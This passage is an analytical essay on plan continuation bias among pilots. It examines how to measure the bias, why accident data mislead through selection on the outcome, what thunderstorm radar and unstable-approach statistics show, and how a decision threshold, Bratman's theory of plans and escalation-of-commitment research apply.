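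The most relevant point for plan continuation bias is that situation awareness can be measured separately from performance. A researcher can pause a flight simulation, hide the displays, and ask the pilot about altitude, weather and nearby traffic. The answers give a score that doesn't depend on what the pilot does next. A pilot may score badly and still make a good decision, or the reverse, so a low score can help to explain a poor decision without simply restating it.

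Plan continuation bias needs a similar measure. If researchers record only whether the pilot continued, they are using the behaviour as the measure of its own cause. They could instead ask pilots how dangerous the weather in the same report is, and see whether those already on their way rate it as less dangerous than those who haven't set off. Parasuraman and colleagues show that a term isn't worthless just because it began as everyday language or refers to something in the mind. But they don't defend plan continuation bias, and their success with other concepts doesn't validate it.

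Dekker and Hollnagel would rather study what people do than infer uncertain states of mind. Following their advice, researchers might record when crews go around and in what conditions, without proposing a bias. These records would be enough to find many regularities, but could miss a difference between two pilots who behave alike for different reasons. In *State of science*, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) reviewed 60 years of theories and methods on the wider subject of "human error" and described debates that had begun more than 30 years earlier as unresolved.

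In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) broaden their criticism, objecting to the habit of treating people as unreliable machine parts whose variability must be reduced. They argue that work depends on this variability because designers and rule-writers can never foresee all the conditions that workers will meet. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams had to go through an elaborate set-up before each heart-bypass operation to get a usable display from their new monitors, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker recommend asking workers why it makes sense to work as they do.

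For plan continuation, this suggests that flying may depend partly on a readiness to carry on in imperfect conditions. That is a good reason not to call every continuation a defect, but there could still be a bias, since a habit can be useful overall and still cause predictable mistakes. The two camps also give different practical advice. Berman and Dismukes want airlines that are serious about their approach limits to publish, train and check them as hard-and-fast rules. Hollnagel and Dekker also want to keep variability within acceptable limits, but not through constraints and compliance.

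### Four tests for a mechanism

If plan continuation bias is a mechanism, it should pass four tests that a mere label would fail.

If plan continuation bias explains behaviour, reviewers should be able to identify it without knowing the outcome. They could examine accident flights and safe ones mixed together, seeing each flight only up to the point of decision. The behaviour is fairly easy to identify this way using an airline's approach limits, because an aircraft can break them and still land safely. The bias is harder to identify. Reviewers would need some sign that the plan had affected the pilot's judgement, such as the pilot dismissing a report that he would have taken seriously before setting off. If they see the bias only in flights that crashed, they are basing their judgement on the crash.

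*It predicts when people will continue.* Saying that pilots sometimes press on is too vague to be useful. A proper prediction would also specify when they will change their plan. If the late cues are equally clear, the NASA group's suggestion implies that pilots will be more likely to continue near the end of a task than in the middle. Dekker's account gives no reason to expect that difference unless the strength or order of the cues also changes.

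If the term explains behaviour, changing the proposed cause should change what pilots do even when the cues stay the same. To test whether having a plan under way is the cause, researchers can give the same evidence to pilots who have been following the plan and to pilots who have no history with it. The newcomers must receive the earlier reassuring reports as well as the later warnings, or the groups will differ in information as well as history. If both groups continue equally often, having a plan under way is probably not the cause. Researchers can test other proposed causes in the same way, for example by turning an airline's guidelines into firm rules and counting go-arounds under similar conditions.

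*Researchers can tell plan continuation bias apart from rival explanations.* A crew may continue because they misread the weather, correctly judge the risk to be small, fear the company's reaction, or have no time to think. All of these can produce the same radar track. Asking pilots to estimate the danger before they choose would help to separate a misreading from a willingness to take the risk. But a pilot who sees the danger and continues may be attached to the plan or may expect trouble for diverting. To separate those two, researchers would have to vary the penalty for diverting independently of the pilot's history with the plan.

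## How often do people continue without harm?

Accident files leave out the flights on which crews continued and nothing went wrong. Suppose investigators have studied 100 accidents in which the crew met signs of trouble beforehand, and that in 90 of them the crew continued. (These numbers are invented.) A two-by-two table shows how much the investigators still don't know:

| | Accident | No accident |
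|---|---|---|
| Crew continued | 90 | unknown |
| Crew changed the plan | 10 | unknown |

The risk of continuing is the number of continuing crews who had an accident, divided by the number of all crews who continued, so accident counts alone aren't enough to calculate it. Suppose a million crews met the same signs and 100 had accidents, 90 after continuing and 10 after changing their plan. If 900,000 crews continued, the risk was 1 in 10,000 for both groups. If only 500,000 continued, continuing was nine times as risky as changing the plan. If 970,000 continued, the crews who changed their plan were more than three times as likely to have an accident as those who didn't.

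Statisticians call this problem selection on the outcome. If a researcher picks cases because they ended badly and looks for what they have in common, anything that most crews do will turn up in most of them, whether or not it is dangerous. The NASA group's count of nine accidents out of 19 has this weakness, and the same kind of argument still appears. In 2026, AVweb reported on a National Business Aviation Association review of 40 safety events from the first quarter of the year. An official of the association said the data already pointed to "the need for strict adherence to stabilized approach criteria", although many of the investigations were still open. The advice may well be right, but the review can't show how many crews ignored the same criteria that quarter and landed normally, because it included only events in which something went wrong.

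Filling in the whole table would show whether accidents are more common among crews who continue than among crews who change their plans. It would not prove that continuing causes accidents, because the crews who changed their plans may have faced worse conditions.

### Reports from flights that did not crash

Orasanu and Martin proposed using pilots' voluntary incident reports to look beyond accidents. In 2000, researchers searched 276 such reports for plan continuation errors. Orasanu and colleagues noted that these errors appear in incident reports involving weather decisions, so a reviewer can recognize the behaviour even when no crash followed.

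The reports are much less useful for estimating risk. A pilot who carries on through some rain and lands normally has nothing to report, so uneventful flights are mostly missing. Ross and Tomko, in *Go-Around Noncompliance During Unstabilized Approaches and Landings in Commercial Aviation*, used voluntary reports from US airline flying and found that crews on unstable approaches were significantly less likely to make the required go-around than to continue. An unstable approach is one outside the airline's limits for speed, descent rate, path or configuration. *Exploring Unstable Approaches in Aviation Utilising Functional Resonance Analysis Method* draws on 195 near-miss reports from a single airline and traces much of the variation between approaches to speed control, configuring the aircraft and talking to air traffic control. Both studies help explain how approaches go wrong, but neither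 sample includes the uneventful flights needed to estimate risk.

### What crews did near storms at Dallas

Radar records every flight, including those no one would report. *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (Rhoda and Pawlak, 1999) combined aircraft tracks with weather radar for 63 hours on nine thunderstorm days at Dallas-Fort Worth in 1997. Of the roughly 4,300 aircraft that arrived during those hours, 1,279 encountered storms, some more than once. They flew through the storm in 1,310 of the 1,952 encounters and went around it in the other 642.

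Software found the penetrations by comparing each aircraft's position with the rain there. A human analyst found the deviations by watching animations of the flights and judging which aircraft had turned because of weather. An analyst can miss a slight turn, which would make crews look more persistent than they were. The threshold for a penetration was also low enough to include moderate rain, so the total of 1,310 is not a count of dangerous choices.

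The heavier storms are more informative because air traffic controllers have a rule of thumb that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or above on the US National Weather Service's six-level scale. Crews flew through such rain in 26 per cent of encounters more than 25 km from the airport (157 of 611) and 90 per cent of encounters within 25 km (266 of 297).

Far from the airport, the crews' choices followed the weather closely. The amount of liquid water in the column of air alone accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in their choices. Rhoda and Pawlak also built a statistical model from storm intensity and the extent of the rain, and it correctly predicted more than 80 per cent of choices in encounters they had held back for testing. Within 20 to 30 km of the airport, nearly all crews flew through the storm regardless of its strength. No weather variable predicted the choice there, partly because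 so few crews deviated that there was hardly any variation to predict.

Three other circumstances made penetration more likely:

- **Lateness.** More than 25 km out, crews who had already flown at least 15 minutes longer than scheduled went through heavy weather in 14 of 36 encounters, against 31 of 175 for the rest.
- **Following another aircraft.** Crews went through heavy weather in 56 per cent of encounters if another aircraft had used the same route in the previous ten minutes, and in 26 per cent if none had. Followers were also more likely to go through when the comparison covered only encounters near the airport, although the counts printed for that comparison don't quite match the report's other totals.
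- **Darkness.** Where there was no lightning, crews deviated in 27 per cent of encounters by day and 11 per cent at night. Where lightning was frequent, the figures were 60 and 31 per cent.

### Persistence or fewer options?

Pilots who avoided heavy rain 50 km out but flew through it just before landing behaved as plan continuation bias would predict, especially if the bias grows as a task nears completion. The effect of lateness also fits, since a late crew has more reason to want to land.

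But many other things change as an aircraft nears the runway. Rhoda and Pawlak point out that there is less room to turn aside without leaving the landing sequence. The crew is busier, and the aircraft's radar picks up more ground clutter and may be too low to show the core of the storm. Controllers near the airport pass on wind-shear alerts, so a crew that hears none may be reassured. Flying around a storm at this stage is also more likely to lead to an abandoned approach, a long wait in the air or a diversion.

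Some of these explanations can be checked against the Dallas data. If workload and a poor radar picture were the main reasons, crews who had to make several turns before landing should have gone through heavy weather more often than crews who flew straight in. The turning crews went through it in 67 of 79 encounters (85%) and the straight-in crews in 14 of 16 (88%), which is not a significant difference. But with only 16 straight-in encounters, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

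The effects of darkness and of following another aircraft suggest that pilots' decisions depend partly on the information they have. At night, a pilot can't see the shape of a cloud as well. Attachment to the plan doesn't obviously explain why the same crew would deviate half as often after sunset. Pilots approaching an airport share a radio frequency and hear whether the aircraft ahead had a rough ride, so a crew that continues after three others have landed safely has some evidence that the route is passable. That evidence is imperfect because wind shear can develop in the few minutes between aircraft. Even the effect of lateness has more than one explanation, since an aircraft that has flown longer than planned has less fuel left for a detour.

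In a follow-up at Memphis, *Aircraft Encounters with Thunderstorms in Enroute vs. Terminal Airspace Above Memphis, Tennessee*, Rhoda, Kocab and Pawlak (2002) compared crews passing overhead with crews arriving during the same storms, on six days in 1999. They found that the 1,187 flights passing overhead entered level 2 rain only six times and never entered anything heavier. The 728 arriving aircraft appeared to fly through rain of level 2 or above 414 times, and deviated 444 times.

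Avoiding a storm was much more disruptive for arriving crews than for crews at cruising altitude. A cruising crew could often fly over a storm, or around it with two slight turns. An arriving crew that turned away in the last few minutes usually lost its place in the landing queue and might have to fly back through the storms it had just left. If it had enough fuel for only one approach, turning away could mean diverting to another airport.

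Rhoda and colleagues add that in the last 10 to 15 miles nearly all pilots stay on course until one of them deviates. The crews are therefore not deciding independently, so 266 penetrations are much weaker evidence than 266 independent decisions would be. This also suggests that pilots near the runway will change their plan when another crew gives them a clear reason. Something similar seems to have happened at Dallas on 19 May 1997, when traffic managers stopped all arrivals. They logged wind-shear alerts on every runway and pilots refusing approaches.

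The radar studies show that crews are much more willing to fly through a storm near the runway than far from it. We can't tell from these studies how much of this difference is due to persistence, because the disadvantages of turning away, the quality of the information and the closeness of the goal all change with distance. The studies also recorded crews' choices but not whether anyone was harmed. Turning away could also be dangerous. At Dallas, severe weather sometimes filled the airspace set aside for abandoned approaches, and when the first crew broke off its approach, several aircraft turned abruptly into storms with very heavy rain, wind shear and even microbursts, which are intense downdraughts.

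### Unstable approaches in their thousands

Airline policies generally require crews to go around if an approach is unstable, so a crew that lands anyway has continued despite a written rule to change plans.

Blajev and Curtis (2017) report, in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, written for the Flight Safety Foundation, that 3.5 to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that crews continue 95 to 97 per cent of those to a landing. The Foundation's announcement of the report gave round figures of 4 per cent unstable and about 3 per cent of those ending in a go-around. At those rates, a million approaches would include 40,000 unstable ones, of which crews would go around from 1,200 and continue 38,800.

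These estimates are long-standing, and Blajev and Curtis took them partly from a review of the year 2011. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a column in an aviation trade publication, gives a similar range of 3 to 5 per cent for go-arounds and calls the problem decades old. *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* (2026), from Britain's aviation regulator, the CAA, describes a recent increase in the number of unstable approaches that crews continue to a landing, based on mandatory reports and operators' safety data. The proportion may not have risen, since there may have been more flights or fuller reporting. The CAA also acknowledges that an unstable approach does not always end badly.

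If 97 per cent of crews continue, then about 97 per cent of the accidents that follow unstable approaches will involve a crew that continued, even if continuing makes no difference to the risk. Blajev and Curtis also cite an earlier task force that studied 76 approach-and-landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997 and found that crews had begun a go-around in 17 per cent of them. That is high compared with the normal rate of 3 per cent after unstable approaches, although the task force said it had expected more. If all 76 approaches had been unstable, these figures would mean that crews who went around were more than six times as likely to end up in the sample as crews who continued.

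That would be a poor argument against go-arounds, because some of the approaches may have been stable, and crews may go around mainly when things are already very bad. But it shows that a low rate of go-arounds among accidents may not be evidence against continuing, even though it looks like it.

### How much riskier is an unstable approach?

Blajev and Curtis report that, over 16 years, just over half of landing excursions (in which the aircraft runs off the runway) followed a fully stable approach. An excursion is still much more likely after an unstable approach, because stable approaches are 24 times as common as unstable ones.

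Suppose that 48 per cent of excursions follow unstable approaches, and that 4 per cent of approaches are unstable. Dividing the share of excursions by the share of approaches gives a relative rate for each group, and the ratio between the two rates is

(0.48 ÷ 0.04) ÷ (0.52 ÷ 0.96) = 12 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 22.

An unstable approach is therefore about 22 times as likely as a stable one to end in an excursion. The two shares are enough to calculate this ratio because the total number of excursions cancels out.

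The result depends heavily on the 48 per cent, and other data give different shares. IATA's *Examining Unstable Approaches* (2022), from the airlines' international trade association, covers accidents between 2016 and 2020. Its table lists 70 runway and taxiway excursions, 14 of them with an unstable approach as a contributing factor, which is 20 per cent. (The text gives 33 per cent, but that appears to be the share of unstable-approach accidents that were excursions.) The same calculation can be applied to other kinds of accident, again assuming that 4 per cent of approaches are unstable:

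| Type of accident | Share involving an unstable approach | Risk relative to a stable approach |
|---|---|---|
| Hard landings, 2016–2020 (IATA) | 54% (15 of 28) | about 28 times |
| Landing excursions over 16 years (Blajev and Curtis) | about 48% | about 22 times |
| All approach-and-landing accidents, 2016–2020 (IATA) | 26% | about 8 times |
| Runway and taxiway excursions, 2016–2020 (IATA) | 20% (14 of 70) | about 6 times |
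| All approach-and-landing accidents, 2012–2016 (IATA figure cited in *Exploring Unstable Approaches in Aviation Utilising Functional Resonance Analysis Method*) | 16% | about 5 times |

The estimates range from 5 to 28, so the exact figure of 22 deserves little weight. But all are well above 1, and on these assumptions the ratio would fall to 1 only if unstable approaches were involved in no more than 4 per cent of accidents.

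The two shares also come from different datasets. The rate of unstable approaches comes from monitoring normal flights, and airlines that monitor well may differ from those that have the accidents. If 8 per cent of approaches worldwide were unstable, the ratio for landing excursions would be about 11 instead of 22. Airlines also set different limits, which IATA warns makes comparisons between airlines unreliable.

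Weather is a more serious problem. IATA lists strong winds, wind shear and turbulence among the main causes of unstable approaches, and the same conditions make it harder to stay on the runway after touchdown. Some of the aircraft that left the runway after an unstable approach might have done so even after a stable one in the same wind. Tired crews and late runway changes could also make both unstable approaches and runway departures more likely. The true effect of an unstable approach is probably smaller than the simple ratio, but we can't tell from these figures how much smaller.

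The average also combines very different approaches. The Burbank flight was far outside its airline's limits, but an approach may also count as unstable if it is slightly outside one of them. Blajev and Curtis acknowledge that the Foundation's existing guidance may encourage go-arounds from approaches of very low risk. If crews tend to continue mildly unstable approaches and abandon severely unstable ones, the average understates the risk of continuing a severely unstable one.

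### The risk of going around

The ratio of 22 compares unstable approaches with stable ones. But a crew already on an unstable approach must choose between landing and going around. Comparing those two risks would require knowing what happened to the 1,200 crews in every million approaches who went around.

Going around can be dangerous too. Blajev and Curtis say that loss of control is a greater risk during a go-around than in other phases of flight. They also report, from crews' own accounts, that one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding one of the aircraft's performance limits. If every crew followed the rules, there would be 38,800 more go-arounds per million approaches. At one in ten, nearly 3,900 of these would have a potentially hazardous outcome, although very few would be accidents.

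Blajev and Curtis also estimate that deciding to go around could prevent about half of all accidents. This figure comes from identifying past accidents that a go-around would have avoided, so it doesn't subtract the accidents that additional go-arounds would cause. They recognise this problem and write that crews should go around only when the unstable approach is riskier than the go-around. Whether it is reasonable to continue also depends on what else the crew stands to lose by doing so.

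### Higher risk, but rarely an accident

IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) lists 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights, including seven runway excursions. If the older rates still held, crews continued about 1.5 million unstable approaches in 2025. The 51 accidents can't all have followed such approaches, because they include mid-air collisions and damage on the ground. Even if they had, there would have been more than 29,000 continued approaches for each accident. If all seven excursions followed continued approaches, the excursion rate was less than one in 200,000. IATA counts only accidents with a death or major damage, so including minor excursions would raise these rates, but continuing would still almost always end safely.

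The base rate (how often something happens in all cases, not only those that ended badly) therefore shows that an accident is not the likely result of continuing. Continuing may still raise the risk, because an accident can be 22 times as likely and still be very rare.

Pilots would have trouble learning this difference from experience. A pilot who continued ten unstable approaches a year for 40 years would make 400 such landings. If one in 200,000 of these landings ended in an excursion, the pilot's chance of having one would be about 1 in 500. Nearly all such pilots would retire without an excursion, whether the practice had multiplied their risk by 22 or left it unchanged.

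## When is continuing the reasonable choice?

A bias is a departure from a standard, so anyone who says that a crew continued out of bias needs a standard for when continuing is right. That standard should compare the average consequences of continuing and of going around, given what the crew could know at the time. A safe landing doesn't show that continuing was right, because nearly every crew that continues an unstable approach lands safely. A rule against taking any risk wouldn't work either, since going around also has risks.

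### A threshold for changing the plan

Suppose that changing the plan costs an amount *c* whatever happens, in fuel, delay and inconvenience. Continuing costs nothing extra if all goes well, but there is a probability *p* that it ends in harm, with an extra loss of *L*. Over many such occasions, continuing costs *pL* on average. Changing the plan is therefore the better choice when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*L*.

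The ratio *c*/*L* is the continuation threshold, the probability of harm above which the crew should change its plan.

As an invented example, suppose a go-around is a loss of 1 unit and an accident is a loss of 2,000. The threshold for going around is then an accident probability of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. The crew starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident and receives a warning that is four times as likely on an approach that will end in an accident as on one that won't. By Bayes' rule, the warning raises the odds of an accident from 1:9,999 to 4:9,999, a probability of about 0.0004, which is still below the threshold. A second, independent warning of the same strength raises the odds to 16:9,999, a probability of about 0.0016, which is above it.

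| Evidence so far | Probability of harm | Average cost of continuing | Cost of changing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 1 | Continue |
| One warning | 0.0004 | 0.8 | 1 | Continue |
| Two warnings | 0.0016 | 3.2 | 1 | Change |

If 10,000 crews continued after one warning, about four would come to harm, for a total loss of 8,000 units. If 10,000 continued after two warnings, about 16 would come to harm, for a loss of 32,000. In either case, the loss would be 10,000 if all the crews went around instead. Continuing is therefore the better choice after one warning but not after two. A reviewer who judged by the outcome would wrongly fault a crew that continued after one warning and crashed, and would wrongly approve of a crew that continued after two and landed safely, as about 9,984 out of 10,000 would.

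The second warning has its full effect only if it brings new information. If a dispatcher and a controller are reading the same radar picture, hearing from both adds little, and the probability stays near 0.0004. A reassuring report can also cancel a warning. A report of calmer wind that is four times as likely on a safe approach as on an unsafe one would bring the probability back from 0.0016 to 0.0004. A reviewer of Flight 1420 who listed the gusts but left out the calmer report could therefore condemn a reasonable choice even with a sound standard.

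The comparison also has to include the danger of changing the plan. If a go-around carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an equally bad accident, that would add 0.2 to the expected loss from going around and raise the threshold for doing so to 0.0006.

The threshold can also rise during a flight, because turning away late causes a greater loss, as it did at Memphis. If the loss from changing plans rose from 1 to 4 as an aircraft neared the runway, the threshold would rise to 0.002, and a crew with two warnings should continue. Greater willingness to continue near the end of a task is therefore not, by itself, a sign of bias.

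Continuing a business project after bad news can be reasonable in the same way. Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in *Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs*, used the expected rate of return on a project's future costs to examine when bad news should affect the decision to finish it. Suppose a company has spent £9 million on a building, needs another £2 million to complete it, and can then sell it for £5 million. The bad news shows that the company should not have started the project, which loses £6 million overall, but the company is still right to finish because spending another £2 million brings in £5 million.

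### Why plans should resist second thoughts

Working out whether to change a plan takes time and attention, which the formula does not yet include. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Michael Bratman argues that, for this reason, it can be reasonable to keep to a plan that one would not choose afresh. People plan ahead because they can't think everything through at the moment of action, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. A plan would help with neither if they reconsidered it every time they learned something new.

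Bratman contrasts this with Donald Davidson's view that an intention is like an interim report, which there is no general reason to act on once the beliefs behind it turn out to be wrong. In one of Bratman's examples, someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and discovers on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. If thinking again wouldn't change her mind, she loses nothing by not reconsidering. Even if it would, Bratman thinks she can reasonably go to the theatre when the gain from changing her mind wouldn't outweigh the trouble of reconsidering, although she would have chosen differently if starting from scratch.

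In the worked example, a crew with two warnings would save 2.2 units on average by changing its plan. If reconsidering the plan distracted the pilots from flying enough to lose them more than that, they would do better to continue.

People seldom make this calculation either. They rely on habits that determine when they reconsider, and Bratman judges such a habit by its expected long-run effects. If the habit is reasonable, so is keeping to the plan because of it, which means that some decisions that look wrong on their own are reasonable. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains why even a good habit will lead to mistakes. A trigger for reconsidering is useful only if it takes less effort than full deliberation. If it also predicted perfectly what full deliberation would conclude, nobody would need to deliberate. A workable trigger will therefore sometimes prompt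 needless reconsideration, and may sometimes fail to prompt it when it is needed.

Cariani builds on *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988), which presents a design for an artificial agent. The agent faces a trade-off between reconsidering its plans too often and too rarely, as Dekker says people do when they work in changing conditions. Cariani also distinguishes reconsidering a plan from revising it. A crew that reopens the question of whether to land and decides to go ahead has reconsidered its plan, even though it acts the same way as a crew that never reopened the question.

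*Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning* (Makowski, 2016) describes another of Bratman's reasons for keeping plans stable, a snowball effect in which acting on a plan changes the world so that continuing makes more sense. An aircraft on approach gets closer to one runway and further from the alternatives. But Makowski thinks that Bratman gives too much weight to inertia, and that plans should also be flexible enough to suit their surroundings, especially unstable ones. A habit of rarely reconsidering that serves a crew well in cruise might therefore serve it badly near a thunderstorm.

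Bratman's argument is weakest when the airline has already set limits for the crew to check. At Burbank, the pilots could compare their speed at 1,000 feet with a published limit instead of reassessing the whole approach. That check takes a moment, so the effort of reconsidering was a poor reason to skip it. The argument is stronger when a crew has to interpret vague weather reports while flying a busy approach.

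### Dilemmas under ambiguous feedback

Researchers in business and psychology had a parallel dispute about "escalation of commitment", which means putting more resources into a failing course of action. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) suggested that people may increase their commitment after bad results because they need to justify their earlier choice. *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action* (Bowen, 1987) replied that the experiments may not have involved truly failing courses of action. The participants may have continued because the feedback was ambiguous and they faced a real dilemma.

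Bowen gave 208 students an investment task with 14 versions. Among other things, he varied how ambiguous the feedback was and whether the students had criteria for judging it. Students who saw the feedback as clear and negative stopped investing, while those who saw it as more ambiguous reinvested more. Having criteria seemed to reduce reinvestment when results fell short of them.

A later laboratory study, *The effects of feedback equivocality on escalation of commitment*, found much the same. Participants repeatedly decided how much to spend on marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and half of each group had a standard for judging it. Then everyone received bad news. Only those who had started with ambiguous feedback increased their spending, and having a standard again weakened the effect.

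These results are evidence against the idea that people continue regardless of what they are told. They don't show that continuing under ambiguity was right, because the probability of harm can still be above the threshold when the evidence is ambiguous. The standard may have worked by defining a bad result for participants, or by stopping them from excusing a result they already knew was bad.

Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues argue in *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon* (1988) that information can show a project is failing only if the decision maker already has a credible criterion for judging it. They complain that nobody had explained how a situation could be both "failing" and "uncertain". They also built a computer model of a manager who keeps updating estimates of a project's costs and benefits as money is spent and results come in. The model produced what observers would call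 escalation even though the manager made no errors. Sound reasoning can therefore lead to escalation, though a simulation can't establish how often it does.

Radzicki and colleagues dispute the case of EXPO 86, a world's fair in Vancouver that Ross and Staw had presented as a prototype of escalation. Its projected cost rose from $78 million to $1.5 billion, and it lost more than $300 million on operations. William Bennett, the provincial premier who had backed the fair throughout, told them that its aims included attracting tourists, encouraging trade and developing the site. Given those aims, the fair could have been worth holding at a loss. But Bennett was defending a costly project, so he had good reason to emphasise benefits that don't appear in its accounts.

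The continuation threshold resolves the puzzle about "failing" and "uncertain". A crew with two warnings is uncertain whether it will crash, and will probably land safely, but on the example's numbers it should still go around. A 1 in 625 chance of disaster is a good reason to stop when the possible loss is large enough, although Radzicki and colleagues write that there is no reason to stop investing unless one's expectations "suggest disaster". They are right, however, that the criterion must be set before the outcome occurs.

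Ambiguity does not explain every case. Boehne and Paese (2002) asked people whether to continue a hypothetical property development, and told them the expected sale price so that they could calculate whether finishing was worthwhile. The participants also had to explain their reasoning to the experimenter. How close the project was to completion still influenced them more than the economics justified. The hypothetical project had no outcome, so the researchers could identify this departure from the economic standard without hindsight.

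### Disputed numbers and easy excuses

Nobody gives pilots a figure for how much worse an accident is than a go-around. In the worked example, continuing after one warning is right only if an accident is less than 2,500 times as bad as a go-around, and going around after two is right only if it is more than 625 times as bad. Few people could defend so exact a figure. It also depends on whose concerns are included, since a captain may consider his own embarrassment, an airline the missed connections, and passengers mainly the danger to their lives. The probability of an accident is just as uncertain, because pilots rarely know how much more common a particular warning is on dangerous approaches than on safe ones.

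Orasanu and Martin help show which decisions a reviewer can judge firmly. Some decisions have a prescribed response, as when an aircraft exceeds its take-off weight limit, and a reviewer can check whether the crew applied it. Others involve legitimate trade-offs, such as diverting to an airport with better maintenance or to one with better onward connections, and may have no single best answer. In still others, the crew has to invent an option, and Orasanu and Martin would count almost any workable solution as a success. They also think a mistaken assessment is easier to identify than a mistaken choice, because the level of risk is knowable in principle.

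Uncertain numbers also make it easy to excuse any choice. If a crew continued after two warnings, a sympathetic reviewer can suppose that they took the second to be a repeat of the first, or that they feared their employer's reaction so much that a go-around was a loss of 4 units to them instead of 1. Either assumption makes the decision reasonable, and a reviewer who already knows what the crew did can always find one that does. Local rationality is a good reason to find out what the crew believed and feared, but claims about this need evidence, such as the cockpit recording or the company's past treatment of pilots who diverted.

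Bowen, in *Contrasting Perspectives on Rationality and the Analysis of Performance Outcomes* (1990), wants to judge decisions as reasonable or unreasonable instead of correct or incorrect. This standard can also count against people who succeed, since he accepts that an organization may have good grounds to dismiss a manager whose results were excellent. In a footnote he adopts a more extreme position, taken from Karl Weick, that interpretations of a situation are never true or false, only more or less reasonable. That is hard to accept in aviation, where a crosswind either exceeds the limit or doesn't. Another footnote quotes Kahneman and Tversky's warning against both "overly strict interpretations, which treat reasonable answers as errors", and charitable ones that rationalize every response.

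### A definition that needs no outcome

Comparing people with each other avoids most of the dispute over numbers. On this definition, a person shows plan continuation bias if, with the same evidence, costs and options, they continue because they are already committed to the plan, where someone without that history would not. Nobody can observe the same pilot both with and without the history, so researchers have to compare groups:

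bias = share of committed people who continue − share of newcomers who continue.

In the fresh-start comparison, if 70 per cent of committed pilots continue and 50 per cent of newcomers do, the bias is 20 percentage points. Researchers can measure this without knowing how any flight would have ended or agreeing on *p*, *c* and *L*, as long as these are the same for both groups. The comparison can also be made with AI agents.

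Pannell Discussions' *Thinking like an economist 14* (2005) gives an everyday example of the past affecting a choice. People are more likely to return a faulty CD to the shop if they spent their own money and effort getting it than if it was a gift. Yet the trip to the shop and the benefit of a working CD are the same in both cases. Economists call this influence of past spending and effort the sunk-cost fallacy. The article acknowledges that the recipient of a gift might also worry about what the giver would say. That worry is about a future consequence, so a fair comparison would have to remove it or make it apply to both groups.

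With pilots, the newcomer would have to take over the same aircraft at the same height, with the same fuel and place in the queue, and face the same airline penalty for diverting. It is less obvious how to treat a captain's reluctance to admit to himself that he chose badly, but researchers shouldn't try to reproduce it in the newcomer, because it comes from the history whose effect they want to measure.

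The newcomer also needs to know why the crew chose the plan. Quartz's *There's actually reason to throw good money after bad* describes a theory from the researcher Baliga that people use past spending as a clue to reasons they have forgotten. A doctoral student may not remember why the degree seemed so important, but infers from the years and thousands of dollars already spent that the reasons must have been good. If the committed group has this clue and the newcomers don't, the groups differ in evidence as well as commitment.

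Bratman's point that reconsidering a plan takes effort raises another difficulty. A newcomer has to make a decision anyway, while a committed pilot has to interrupt what he is doing to make one. Researchers can remove this difference by stopping both groups at the same moment and asking them to choose. But if pilots in real flights continue mainly because nothing prompts them to reconsider, stopping them supplies the missing prompt, and the researchers may find little or no bias.

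The comparison shows whether history affects the choice, but not which group chose better. If newcomers abandoned approaches at a probability of 0.0002 and committed pilots did so at 0.0005, the committed pilots would be biased but also right, on the example's numbers. If both groups continued at 0.0016, neither would show the bias, but both would be choosing badly. One still needs the threshold to call the bias harmful.

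### Missed evidence or a raised threshold

A committed pilot can continue too long either because he underestimates the danger or because he accepts too much of it. Suppose two captains have each received two independent warnings. The probability of harm if they continue is now 0.0016, and they should go around if it exceeds 0.0005. One captain mistakes the second warning for a repeat of the first and puts the probability at 0.0004. On that estimate, he is right to continue. The other captain understands both warnings and puts the probability at 0.0016, but he is so reluctant to abandon the landing that he would go around only above 0.003, six times the proper threshold.

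Both captains land, and they could be distinguished only by their own estimates of the danger. A clearer display might change the mind of the captain who missed the second warning, but it would do little for the one who understood it. A firm rule, or an airline that never questions a go-around, is more likely to change that captain's decision.

Either problem can also occur in a pilot with no attachment to the plan. The fresh-start comparison can separate these cases from bias if the researchers also ask the pilots to estimate the danger. If committed pilots give lower estimates than newcomers given the same reports, commitment affects how they take in the evidence. If the estimates match but committed pilots continue more often, commitment affects how much danger they will accept.

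## Do people continue because they misread the situation?

Investigators of a real accident can seldom tell whether a pilot underestimated the danger or accepted it, because they have only one crew, one set of conditions and one outcome. In a flight simulator, researchers can put many pilots into the same worsening weather, decide beforehand what counts as continuing, and stop the flight before anyone lands or crashes. They can then compare what pilots who continued and pilots who turned back believed about the weather. Because the flights have no outcome, it can't influence the researchers' judgement. The researchers also see every pilot who continued, including those who would have landed safely.

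Most of these experiments concern private pilots flying under visual flight rules, who navigate by looking outside and must keep clear of cloud and poor visibility. Some of these flights stray into instrument conditions, where pilots have to rely on their instruments. According to *Visual Flight Rules (VFR) Flight into Adverse Weather* (Wiegmann and Goh, 2000), such flights accounted for 2.5 per cent of more than 14,000 US accidents outside airline and military flying between 1990 and 1997, but about 11 per cent of the deaths.

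Simulators have their own weaknesses. Pilots are in no physical danger, so they may press on out of curiosity, or they may turn back early because the experiment feels like a test. In *Dimensions of Pilot Experience and their Contribution to Adverse Weather Decision Making*, Udo-Imeh warns of the danger in extrapolating from simulators to real flights, and notes that nearly all research on this kind of accident risk has relied on simulators. The samples are often small. The experimenter also decides in advance what weather calls for a diversion. This keeps hindsight out of the limit, but the limit is still an outsider's judgment, and a pilot may have a sensible reason to go past it.

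### Trainee pilots over Illinois

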